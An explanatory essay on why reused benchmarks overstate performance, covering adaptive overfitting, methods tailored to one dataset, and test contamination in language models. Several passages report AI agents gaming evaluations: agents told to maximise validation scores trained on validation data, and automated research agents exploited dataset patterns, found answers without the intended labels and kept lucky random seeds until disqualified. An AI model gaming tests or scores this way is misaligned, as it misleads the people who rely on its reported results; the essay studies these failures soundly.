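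There are exceptions. In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. The team's public score had a sharp peak that its private score lacked, which *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes to semi-automatic adjustment of the settings to improve the public result. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows several contests with large gaps between public and private scores, but it selected them for having the largest gaps, so they don't show how common such gaps are.

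The size of the test set also matters. The ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and its organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Even if the participants had fixed all 10,000 entries in advance, the formula for fixed models would guarantee each score only to within about 25 percentage points. The typical error would be much smaller, but a reassuring result from a test of 10,000 images is weak evidence that scores on a test of 100 tasks are reliable.

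### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why reusing a benchmark does so much less harm in practice than in the worst case. These reasons are compatible, and each explains some situations better than others.

As in the best-of-twenty calculation, a thousand models that tend to get the same items right behave like far fewer independent ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers are highly similar, and showed in theory and experiment that this similarity lets a test set stay reliable through more reuse. Models can still improve while remaining similar, since two that are 85% similar can differ in accuracy by up to 15 points. The paper leaves open whether the same holds outside image classification.

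Reusing a test set causes less overfitting when each question has many possible classes. A random answer to a yes-or-no question is right half the time, but a random choice among ten classes is usually wrong, and a low score does little to identify the right label. If the coin-flip contest had ten possible answers per question, the same 1,000 submissions and majority vote would raise the score about five points above chance instead of eleven. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* gives upper and lower limits on this effect, and *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined how much overfitting is possible for any number of classes.

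Having many classes protects a test set less than one would expect from their number. The worst-case analysis assumes an attacker with no idea of the right labels, but someone with a good classifier can often narrow an image down to two or three candidates. This explanation also doesn't apply to a contest with only two classes.

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may protect themselves without intending to. A team that ignores small differences and asks only whether its latest model is well above the previous best is in effect using the Ladder. This would explain how a benchmark could last even when its exact scores are public. A team that adopts every gain of 0.1 points gets no such protection.

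A researcher may look at thousands of scores and still end up with a method that can be described briefly, such as a familiar network with an optimiser, a learning rate and a few tricks. If a description contains at most b bits, there are about 2^b possible descriptions, and 2^b can replace k in the formula for fixed models. On a test of 10,000 items, for example, the score of any method that can be described in 100 bits is within about six points of its true value, with 95% confidence. This holds however many scores the researcher saw, provided that whoever turns the description into a model does so without using the test items.

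### Testing the explanation with AI research agents

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used AI agents to test whether a short description is enough. The test can't be run on human researchers because nobody can erase their memories, but an agent starts each run with only its training and its prompt. All the agents were instances of Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic.

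The eight datasets covered census records, synthetic gene measurements, sentence sentiment, two image classification tasks, image generation, language modelling, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. For each one, an "explorer" agent spent up to several hundred rounds changing a training program, training a model and receiving the model's score on a validation set, without ever seeing the validation examples. Bertran and colleagues also kept a separate set of cases that no agent could use. Scores on the two sets stayed close on all eight datasets, so the researchers saw no sign of overfitting even before they compressed anything.

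For each new best score the explorer had reached, a second agent then read the record of the search and summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens (pieces of text, often short words or parts of words). A third agent, the "reproducer", received only this summary, the training data and some starter code, and trained a model. One slightly longer summary for CIFAR-10 listed the network type, layer widths, optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and stated that the strategy used no altered copies of the training images.

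The reproducer matched the explorer at 38 of 41 points, where a match meant a validation result at most 5% worse in relative terms. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Doubling the summary from 32 to 64 tokens also gave 38 matches. For one language-modelling strategy with about 30 non-default choices, performance held up with a 16-token summary but fell sharply at 8 tokens. On the six datasets tested with an empty summary, the reproducer did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the later improvements must have come from the summaries and not only from what the agent already knew.

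In a second experiment, the explorer was told after each attempt only whether the new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight datasets, it did as well as or slightly better than an explorer that saw full numerical scores. This supports the idea behind the Ladder, since the explorer evidently didn't need the fine differences between scores that a boosting attack exploits.

One-bit feedback also guarantees a limit on the error. Bertran and colleagues allowed at most 50 attempts and seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 attempts in about 14 million ways. Putting 14 million into the formula for fixed models gives an error of at most 4.7 points on 5,000 validation items. A sharper formula for classification reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The observed scores on the validation set and the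 unused cases differed by 0 to 1.9 points.

The guarantee for the summaries is much weaker. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows so many 32-token strings that the formula permits an error of about 20 points on 5,000 items. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, because it treats random strings as being as likely as sensible instructions. The bound also applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

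#### What happened when the agents overfitted on purpose

If the explanation based on short summaries is right, gains from overfitting should be lost in compression. To test this, Bertran and colleagues let the explorer agents read individual validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance by any means. For several datasets they also made overfitting easier by shrinking the validation set, from 5,000 images to 200 on CIFAR-10, or by adding wrong labels. The agents soon began to train on the validation data.

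At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the result on the unused cases. Summaries of up to 128 tokens did not preserve these gains. The reproducer fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38 of these points and at only 6 of the other 64.

The failure of compression is therefore a good way to detect agents that train on the validation data, but it is less informative about the subtler problem of adapting to scores. At 94% accuracy, a relative difference of 5% is 4.7 points, which is larger than any of the average gaps that Fregonara and colleagues found from tuning on the test set. The method would miss an inflation of one point, which is enough to decide many published comparisons.

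The experiment is also better evidence about one agent's search than about a whole field's. For most datasets, Bertran and colleagues made the validation set and the unused set by splitting the standard evaluation data at random. If years of research have tailored common designs to the CIFAR-10 test images, both sets benefit equally, and comparing them won't reveal the tailoring. A summary may also be short because the agent has already learned the field's popular recipes. Bertran and colleagues raise the related concern that the model may have memorised validation data during training. They cite the explorers' gradual progress as evidence against this, and suggest newly collected datasets as a better test.

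### When there are several ways to be best

A contest with one score has one current best, but many language model benchmarks report results on several tasks, and users care about different ones. Allouah and Duchi asked whether the Ladder's protection still holds when there are several criteria and users can weight them however they like.

Their basic example has two criteria and three models, and lower scores are better. The first model scores 0.1 and 0.9, the second 0.4 and 0.4, and the third 0.9 and 0.1. With equal weights, the second model beats the first, with an average of 0.4 against 0.5. If only the second criterion counts, the third model beats both, with 0.1 against 0.9 and 0.4. Each new model is a clear improvement for someone who weights the criteria a certain way, so a system that publishes clear improvements has to publish something every time. More criteria allow longer sequences,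 and each publication reveals a little more about the test items.

For any fixed number of criteria, the required number of test items still grows with log k, but it rises exponentially with the number of criteria. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the required number of test items again grows with √k, as it does for unrestricted adaptive queries. This holds even if the organisers announce only which model is approximately the best under the requested weights, without any scores.

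Allouah and Duchi then attacked saved results from four language model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. They chose two existing models with complementary strengths and created thousands of "routers", each sending each question to one of the two models at random. After seeing the feedback, they kept the routers that had done well and combined them by majority vote, as in the coin-flip example.

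They compared two kinds of feedback. The first revealed a router's overall score only if it set a new record. The second revealed the router's score on each task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A false winner is a final router that ranks first among the genuine models on the reused questions but not on a separate set.

| Benchmark | Routers submitted | False winners, overall records only | False winners, task scores |
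|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 61.2% | 100% |
| Average | | 48.5% | 95.2% |

The final router did not rank first on the separate questions in any of the 250 trials per benchmark. Even feedback on a single overall score produced many false winners, partly because it included every new record, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell to 8.4% for overall scores but only to 66.8% for task scores. Larger margins reduced the rate further but hid some real improvements.

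These results come from a deliberate attack with thousands of meaningless submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. It may rarely matter, either because real models are similar or because developers show restraint. But the reassuring studies of ImageNet and Kaggle mostly concern benchmarks with one main score, so they leave the question open for benchmarks with ten scores. Allouah and Duchi suggest tracing which comparisons guided later models, then checking whether the gains persist on fresh data.

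### Self-improving agents

Adaptive reuse can also happen quickly and without people. Some AI agents improve themselves by proposing changes to their own code or prompts, testing them on a fixed benchmark and keeping the ones that raise the score. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose REUSE, a procedure that limits how often such a system accepts a change that doesn't really help.

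REUSE compares each proposed change with the current system question by question and accepts it only if the evidence is strong enough. The agent learns only which change, if any, was accepted, and never sees a score. The required strength of evidence rises as the search goes on because it accounts for every sequence of decisions that could have led to the current round. If the evaluation questions are a fresh random sample, the probability of accepting even one useless or harmful change stays below a limit chosen in advance, such as 5%.

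Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a task of classifying forest cover, in which a small language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. They ran each procedure 30 times and used 50,000 separate cases to estimate whether each accepted change had really helped. With 2,000 evaluation cases, a procedure that kept the best-scoring change accepted about 390 changes in all, and 75 of them were useless or harmful. REUSE accepted about 96, and none of those were useless or harmful. The final systems had similar average gains of 7.04 and 7.02 points.

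A simpler correction, which divides the permitted error equally among all possible comparisons and ignores adaptivity, also accepted no bad changes. So the experiment doesn't show that accounting for every sequence of decisions was necessary. But the simpler correction was much more conservative, and gained only 2.35 points with 2,000 cases.

The unprotected procedure also gives a rough idea of how much adaptive reuse inflates measured gains when nobody is attacking the test. After scoring up to 1,600 proposals on the same 2,000 cases, the procedure overstated its gain by only 0.43 points on average. With 10,000 cases, the excess was 0.15 points.

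## Methods fitted to the dataset they were developed on

The guarantee behind REUSE applies to new cases from the source that supplied the evaluation questions. A system could follow the procedure for 200 rounds on forest-cover data and accept only changes that really help there, yet some might be useless on any other task. The reusable holdout and the Ladder have the same limit. All three keep a reported score close to S, the method's expected score on the source population, but S may be far from T, its expected score on the target population.

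Tailoring a method to a dataset widens the gap between its performance on fresh items from the same source and its performance on other data. The score on the fresh items can be high and accurate, but people who use the method on other data will get worse results.

### Why a random split cannot reveal tailoring

Suppose a developer is building a program that reads two chatbot replies and predicts which one people preferred. The dataset has 10,000 pairs, and the developer sets aside a random 2,000 for a single final test. The first version uses only the content of the replies. It is confident on half of the pairs, where it is right 90% of the time, and it guesses on the other half. Its accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%.

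In the other 8,000 pairs, the developer notices that people chose the longer reply 80% of the time, and adds a rule to pick the longer reply when the program is unsure. If people also chose the longer reply in 80% of the unsure pairs, accuracy rises to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80% = 85%. The table compares the two versions on this dataset and on two others whose readers have different tastes.

| Test data | How often people prefer the longer reply | Accuracy without the length rule | Accuracy with it |
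|---|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 pairs set aside | 80% | 70% | 85% |
| A second dataset | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| A third, from readers who like short replies | 40% | 70% | 65% |

The developer has followed the textbook rule. If the developer had set aside a different random 2,000 pairs, the remaining 8,000 would have shown the same preference for length, so the method passes the redraw test and R − S averages zero. But S − T is 15 points for the second dataset and 20 for the third.

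The final test cannot detect this because a random split gives both parts of the data the same regularities. Readers preferred longer replies in the 2,000 test pairs for the same reason as in the other 8,000. A larger test set would only estimate the 85% more precisely, and cross-validation would give the same result. Detecting the problem requires data from another source. In this example, the version without the rule scores 70% everywhere, so the whole drop must come from the rule. Real datasets usually differ in difficulty as well, which makes a drop harder to interpret.

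### Unlimited data from one simulator

Reinforcement learning researchers faced this problem early. They study programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards, and they often test these agents in simulated environments. In Mountain Car, a classic example, the agent has to learn to rock an underpowered car back and forth until the car can climb out of a valley.

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) defines evaluation overfitting as doing well in an evaluation without doing well across the conditions it is supposed to represent. Whiteson and colleagues distinguish the familiar data overfitting, in which the output of training fits one sample too closely, from environment overfitting, in which the learning algorithm itself suits one environment but does poorly in others its designer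 intended it for. They credit Falkenauer with first identifying environment overfitting in 1998, under the name "method overfitting".

A simulator practically eliminates data overfitting, since it can generate new data for every test. But it makes environment overfitting easier. In Mountain Car, for example, a designer can try any number of learning rates, starting values and ways of describing the car's position, until the algorithm has hardly anything left to learn about the environment. In the extreme case, the designer could build the best strategy into the algorithm, which would then beat every algorithm that has to learn and would score just as well on any number of new attempts.

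Whiteson and colleagues think that researchers who work with fixed datasets are somewhat better protected, because limited data leave them unsure about the source of the data. The protection is only partial. In the example above, 8,000 pairs were more than enough to discover the preference for length.

One remedy is to test each agent in many environments drawn from a distribution, such as a simulated helicopter that has to hover in a different, unknown wind each time. In the open version, designers know the distribution and can practise on as many environments from it as they like, but the final test uses new ones. In the secret version, they see only a few sample environments. Secrecy also protects against fitting an agent to a distribution that only approximates the real one, but it requires a trusted third party and is hard to maintain for years.

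To show that such a test can reward an agent for adapting, which a single environment cannot do, Whiteson and colleagues created random variations of Mountain Car and two other standard problems, in which the numbers the agent observes could be stretched, shifted or distorted. They compared agents that adjusted to the range of numbers they had seen so far, agents that used a fixed range wide enough for every variation, and agents that were given the correct range each time. For each kind, they picked the best of 3,024 configurations on 25 environments and then ran it on 100 new ones. On all three problems, the adjusting agent did significantly better than the fixed-range agent and about as well as the one given the correct range.

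In a single environment, a designer could find out the range in advance, so the ability to adjust would bring no advantage. The experiment is only a proof of concept, and Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the variations to favour the adjusting agent.

### Five games for development and fifty for testing

A year later, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf et al., 2012) introduced what became one of the field's main benchmarks. The software lets an agent play games written for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console. The games are varied, and commercial developers made them for people, so no researcher could have designed them to suit an algorithm.

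The benchmark came with a protocol to prevent tailoring. Bellemare and colleagues designed their methods and tuned the settings on five games, including Space Invaders, then tested the methods on 50 others chosen at random from 123 suitable games. They wrote that researchers should ideally run this test only once and change nothing afterwards. The protocol allowed agents to learn each test game by playing it, but kept designers from adapting the learning method to those games.

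One of the paper's five methods, DISCO, is designed to detect objects on the screen and track their positions and speeds. It did reasonably well on the development games and much worse on unseen ones. On Asterix, a development game, it scored 755, while the best of the five methods scored 987. On Zaxxon, a test game, it scored 70, while the best method scored 3,365. The gap was smaller on some other games. DISCO was also already the weakest of the five on both development games in the paper's main table, but a developer who had seen only those two results would hardly have expected it to do so badly on Zaxxon.

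Other researchers did not follow the protocol consistently. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) reported that some chose their settings using the entire suite of games and others tuned them separately for each game. They warned that methods could overfit to the standard suite, which had only 60 games, and called for a return to separate development and test games. They also found that the games were too predictable. Each game always started in the same state and responded identically to the same actions, so an agent could get a high score by memorising a sequence of moves. They released a new version that adds some randomness to how the games respond to the agent's actions.

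The length of the test can also shape a method. Researchers originally gave agents 200 million frames of play per game, about 38 days at the console's normal speed, and later added a version of the benchmark that allows just under two hours. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that one could argue the settings of the well-known agent Rainbow were too closely tuned to the long version, and those of the agent DER to the short one.

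This kind of tailoring can make a baseline look weak. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) recounts that SimPLe's developers reported that their method beat Rainbow on the short version. Other researchers then tuned Rainbow for the short version and found it significantly stronger. Part of SimPLe's reported advantage had therefore come from running Rainbow with settings that nobody had chosen for that test.

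Castro also shows that the ranking of Rainbow and an older agent, DQN, can change dramatically depending on which subset of Atari games is used. Many researchers now regard the benchmark as saturated. Castro worries that pursuing higher scores leads to overfitting and makes techniques harder to transfer, and observes that most, if not all, successful practical applications have needed a team of reinforcement learning experts. That need is consistent with methods being tailored to the benchmark, but it is weak evidence for it, since new problems may require expert work for many other reasons.

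Some developers have responded by using the same settings for every task. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* reports that Dreamer, a reinforcement learning algorithm, learned more than 150 tasks with fixed hyperparameters. That leaves little room for tailoring the algorithm to any single task. The settings could still be tailored to the collection as a whole, and only testing on tasks outside it would show this.

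### Automated researchers on a single dataset

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents develop methods for weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn a task from a weaker model's labels. This problem stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The experiment used two small public models, a weak one with about half a billion parameters and a strong one with four billion.

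The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR. EleutherAI, a research organisation, gives the formula as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak),

where "student" is the strong model's score after learning from the weak model's labels, "weak" is the weak model's own score, and "ceiling" is what the strong model achieves after training on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student no better than its teacher gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative value. The gap in this example is 20 points, so one point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05. With a narrower gap, the same amount of noise would have a larger effect.

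The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, which came to 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and their best method reached 0.97.

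Wen and colleagues then tested two of the leading ideas on mathematics and coding tasks that required judging whether a solution was correct. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best idea reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding.

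The second idea's failure is a clear case of tailoring. The method relied heavily on the strong model's judgements before any training, which were much less accurate on code than on chat data. A developer working on chat data would have had no sign that the method depended on them.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset about how helpful replies are. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the top performers and give it a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. The result is therefore probably weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

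#### How the test set became a validation set

The agents never had the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time, so the test data influenced their choice of method. Wen and colleagues say that their test set was essentially a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model from the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation of models. Limiting submissions prevented such behaviour only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

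The 0.97 is therefore probably too high even as a forecast for more chat data of the same kind. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the improvement over 0.23, because the best idea also did very well on mathematics, which the agents had not used to develop it.

#### Shortcuts that survived a change of data

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the intended problem. Some exploited accidental patterns in how the researchers had built a dataset, and others found the answers without using the weak model's labels. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these shortcuts, but Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used them. The researchers had run the main search on chat data because the agents found so many shortcuts for mathematics and coding.

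Each of the three tasks had a second test set, meant to differ from the training data. The coding set contained harder questions from the same collection, and the mathematics set contained questions from a different source. Yet methods that exploited patterns in the dataset also did well on both of these sets.

A likely reason is that the researchers changed the questions but prepared the candidate answers in much the same way, so the same patterns appeared in both sets. In the earlier example, the length rule would pass again on a second dataset with entirely new topics if the same people had labelled it. New data expose tailoring only if they lack the regularity that the method exploits, and a developer who has not noticed that regularity will struggle to choose such data deliberately.

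Wen and colleagues recommend that agents develop methods on several datasets and that researchers then test them on entirely new ones. In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that optimising on only one benchmark did not produce results that generalised, which supports developing methods on several datasets.

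#### Longer searches

Agents can refine a method without fitting it more closely to particular evaluation settings. In *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to improve machine learning methods on 140 tasks, each with at least three evaluation settings. They had marked one setting in each task as different in kind from the others. In the main experiment, an agent could run at most three tests per task. For most models, the gap between the marked setting and the rest shrank from the first proposal to the last, so the refinements carried over to the marked setting.

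Lyu and colleagues got a different result when they used heavier optimisation and gave the system access to only two of three settings. One approach evolved a population of programs, and the other kept training the model on the results of its experiments. In both cases, scores on the visible settings held steady or rose while scores on the hidden setting fell. The evidence is limited, since they tried the second approach on only two tasks, but it suggests that a long search needs more varied development data than a short one.

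### A search that fitted six models

A method found by search can fail to generalise even when the developer cross-validates every candidate. A small experiment in *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) is a stark example. The paper studies AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Testing one model on one benchmark of long tasks costs about $4,000, so it would help to run only some of the tasks and estimate the full score from them.

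Aggarwal and colleagues asked a coding agent to find a good method for choosing 32 of 107 tasks and using a model's scores on them to predict its score on all 107. The agent had the results of six models on the 107 tasks. The researchers cross-validated each candidate method, leaving out one model at a time, and the agent revised its method after seeing the validation error. They also tested each candidate on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw.

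| | At the start of the search | At the end, after 34 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Validation error on the six models | 2.43 points | 0.01 points |
| Error on the seventh model | 3.90 points | 4.00 points |

The search removed almost all of the validation error but did not reduce the error on the seventh model. Each validation prediction was for a model left out of the fitting step, as in proper cross-validation. But the coding agent saw the errors on all six models before choosing its next method, so all six influenced the design. There are more than a billion billion billion ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, and the agent could also change how the method turned the 32 scores into a prediction. With so many options, it could find a method that happened to work for those six models.

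In the forest-cover experiment, scoring up to 1,600 proposals on 2,000 cases overstated the gain by less than half a point. Here, 34 candidates were enough to make the validation error meaningless. The difference is less surprising given that the development data amounted to only six cases. The aim was to predict the scores of new models, so each model counted as one case, however many tasks it had attempted.

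If the seventh model comes from the same population as the other six, the search is an example of adaptive reuse on a tiny sample. If it is a different kind of model, the final method may also be tailored to how the six behave. One withheld model is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The seventh model was also harder to predict from the start, and another withheld model might have shown some improvement. Still, a developer who saw validation error fall by more than 99% would normally conclude that the method had improved.

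### When the dataset is the target

One objection is that tailoring a method to its dataset is often good engineering. A company that wants to predict its own customers' preferences has good reason to exploit their taste for long replies, and someone who wants the best possible Space Invaders player should tune it on Space Invaders. A more general method might well do worse at either job.

Whiteson and colleagues answer this by distinguishing fitting from overfitting. Fitting, which is always desirable, adapts a method to its target population and makes it worse on cases outside that population. Overfitting adapts the method to the evaluation and makes it worse on the target population. The length rule can be either. It is a real gain of 15 points for a company whose customers resemble the people who labelled the dataset, but a loss of five points for one whose customers prefer short replies.

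I think the objection refutes the view that every specialised method is suspect. It does not justify most published claims for new methods, because few readers care about the dataset itself. As Whiteson and colleagues point out, a strategy for Mountain Car has little practical use, and researchers report scores on it as evidence about a wider range of problems. If Mountain Car were the only target, the designer could work out the best strategy in advance and the agent would have nothing to learn.

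A developer can also use this defence after a method has failed elsewhere, by saying that it was only ever meant for the original dataset. The method may well work on that dataset, but it was interesting because it was supposed to work more widely. Even a company with a single source of data usually wants its method to work next year, when its customers may have changed.

### Other reasons for failed transfer

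A method can do worse on new data even if it wasn't fitted to the dataset it was developed on. The new task may be harder for every method, or the people who applied the method to it may have adapted it badly.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted the method poorly for their production test. The method combines the weak model's labels with the strong model's own preferences, which they measured only by asking the strong model to choose between A and B. This signal was too weak to correct many labels. Letting the model reason before it answered might have produced a stronger signal, but they had not tried that. They also tested only one idea, and a gain within the noise does not rule out a small real benefit. The production result is therefore much weaker evidence of tailoring than the second idea's failure on coding, where the researchers had retuned the settings and could identify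 what was missing.

Task difficulty is a less convincing explanation for why the best idea's PGR fell from 0.97 on chat to 0.47 on coding. PGR already allows for some differences in difficulty, because it measures each student against a weak model and a ceiling on the same task. Most of the human-tuned baselines had a PGR of around 0.2 across the three tasks, but this comparison is rough because a PGR that low has little room to fall.

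It also matters whether researchers ran the method again on a new dataset or only tested a model it had already produced. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained models to predict human preferences from a weaker model's labels, then tested them on other preference datasets without further training. One model beat its weak teacher by 0.33 points on the dataset that supplied its training data and by 4.69 points on a second dataset, but fell 2.61 points short on a third. Someone with the third dataset could run the same method on it and might get a good model, so the failure there does not establish that the method is tailored to the first dataset.

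Running the method again is therefore a fairer test, provided it gets as much tuning on the new data as it had on the old. If it then regains its advantage over an equally well-tuned baseline, poor adaptation was probably the reason it had lost that advantage. In the production case, the researchers could start with the richer measures of the model's preferences that they had not tried.

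## Knowing the test questions in advance

Rerunning a method on a new dataset is a fair test only if the dataset is new to every part of the method. Many recent methods include a language model trained on a large share of the public web, so the model may have been trained on the test questions long before the developer chose the test. Some developers also have access to test questions that their competitors have never seen.

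Advance knowledge can take four forms. They inflate different things, and a check that reveals one can miss another.

| Advance knowledge | What it inflates | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Test answers in a model's training data | The model's score on those particular questions | Search the training data, prompt the model to recite the test, or write new questions to match the old ones |
| Practice on the same type of task | Scores on every test of that type, compared with models that practised less | Give all the models the same practice, or change the format of the questions |
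| A developer's access to hidden questions | Scores on those questions, by an amount outsiders cannot work out | Test on questions whose answers the developer never received |
| Familiarity with a public dataset | Scores on tasks from that source or in its usual style | Alter the familiar tasks, or use a less familiar source |

In the earlier notation, leaked answers increase R − S, because the same model would do worse on fresh questions from the same source. Practice on a type of question raises both R and S, so testing on fresh questions of that type cannot detect it.

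### Test answers in the training data

Contamination can happen without anyone cheating. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes: web crawlers copy a benchmark's files from a public repository, bloggers and teachers write up the solutions, and developers train on exercises that resemble the benchmark. Some developers also add the test questions to the training data on purpose.

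Public training collections already contain a lot of test material. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching very large amounts of text, found that one widely used collection of web pages contained 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of dozens of academic subjects, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a test of school science.

Careful developers check for overlap before training. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and a comparison of meaning. *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that exact matching alone misses paraphrased questions and can miss datasets derived from the benchmark. Outsiders can rarely check for overlap because most companies keep their training data private.

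Finding test questions in a model's training data doesn't show that they raised its score. *IronLLM* (2026), a paper on a family of small language models, compared one model's scores on whole benchmarks with its scores on only the questions that had no match in its training data. Removing the matched questions changed most scores only slightly and did not systematically lower them. The model has only 0.6 billion parameters, and larger models may well memorise more.

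### New questions to match old ones

OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned a similar set, GSM1k, to find out whether models did better on the original because they had seen it. Human annotators wrote 2,108 new problems without using language models. After quality checks, 1,375 remained, and the researchers kept the 1,205 that best matched GSM8K in the size of their answers.

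The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more often than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8% lower, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every model size. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. At 80% accuracy, the difference between a model's two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a two-point drop in one model means little, but a drop that recurs across a family is better evidence. Even the affected models had not simply memorised answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half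 of the new problems.

To see whether leaked questions caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but there were exceptions. Math-Shepherd, one of the most affected models, assigned it a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data contained a few GSM8K problems, assigned it a high probability but showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems or picked checkpoints by their benchmark scores, neither of which requires leaked questions.

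The team tested these models between April and July 2024. The results are no longer a good reason to assume that a new model wasn't trained on the test questions, since by late 2026 at least one model could reproduce most of the GSM8K test from memory.

### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence of contamination so far. It covers 20 benchmarks and four public base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. Developers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples and then a question. The researchers did the same, but let the model keep writing after it had answered.

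Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, along with any answer options and the reference answer, and no part of it appeared in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued through a programming test in its original order and copied the misspelling "examble".

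| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K, leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score on the 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
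| The same, with no credit for leaked questions | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

A zero means only that this probe found no leakage. The probe can also give false positives. All four models appeared to leak 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, probably because a model that sees one sentence of a pair can work out the other.

ERNIE falls from first place to last when leaked questions earn no credit. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, because it assumes the model would have got every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's published scores suggest it would have got many of them right. It answered about 86% correctly on the fifth of GSM8K that it did not recite, compared with 92% on the rest. On OpenBookQA the figures were 97% and 99%. Either ERNIE can solve most of these problems without remembering them, or it had also seen the remaining questions and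 the probe missed them. Only testing it on new questions could show which is true. ERNIE's drop therefore shows that the original ranking is unreliable, but not that ERNIE is the weakest of the four models.

### Less direct signs of memory

Researchers often have to test models they can't prompt this way. One approach is to compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. A drop after the cutoff suggests that the model memorized some of the older questions.

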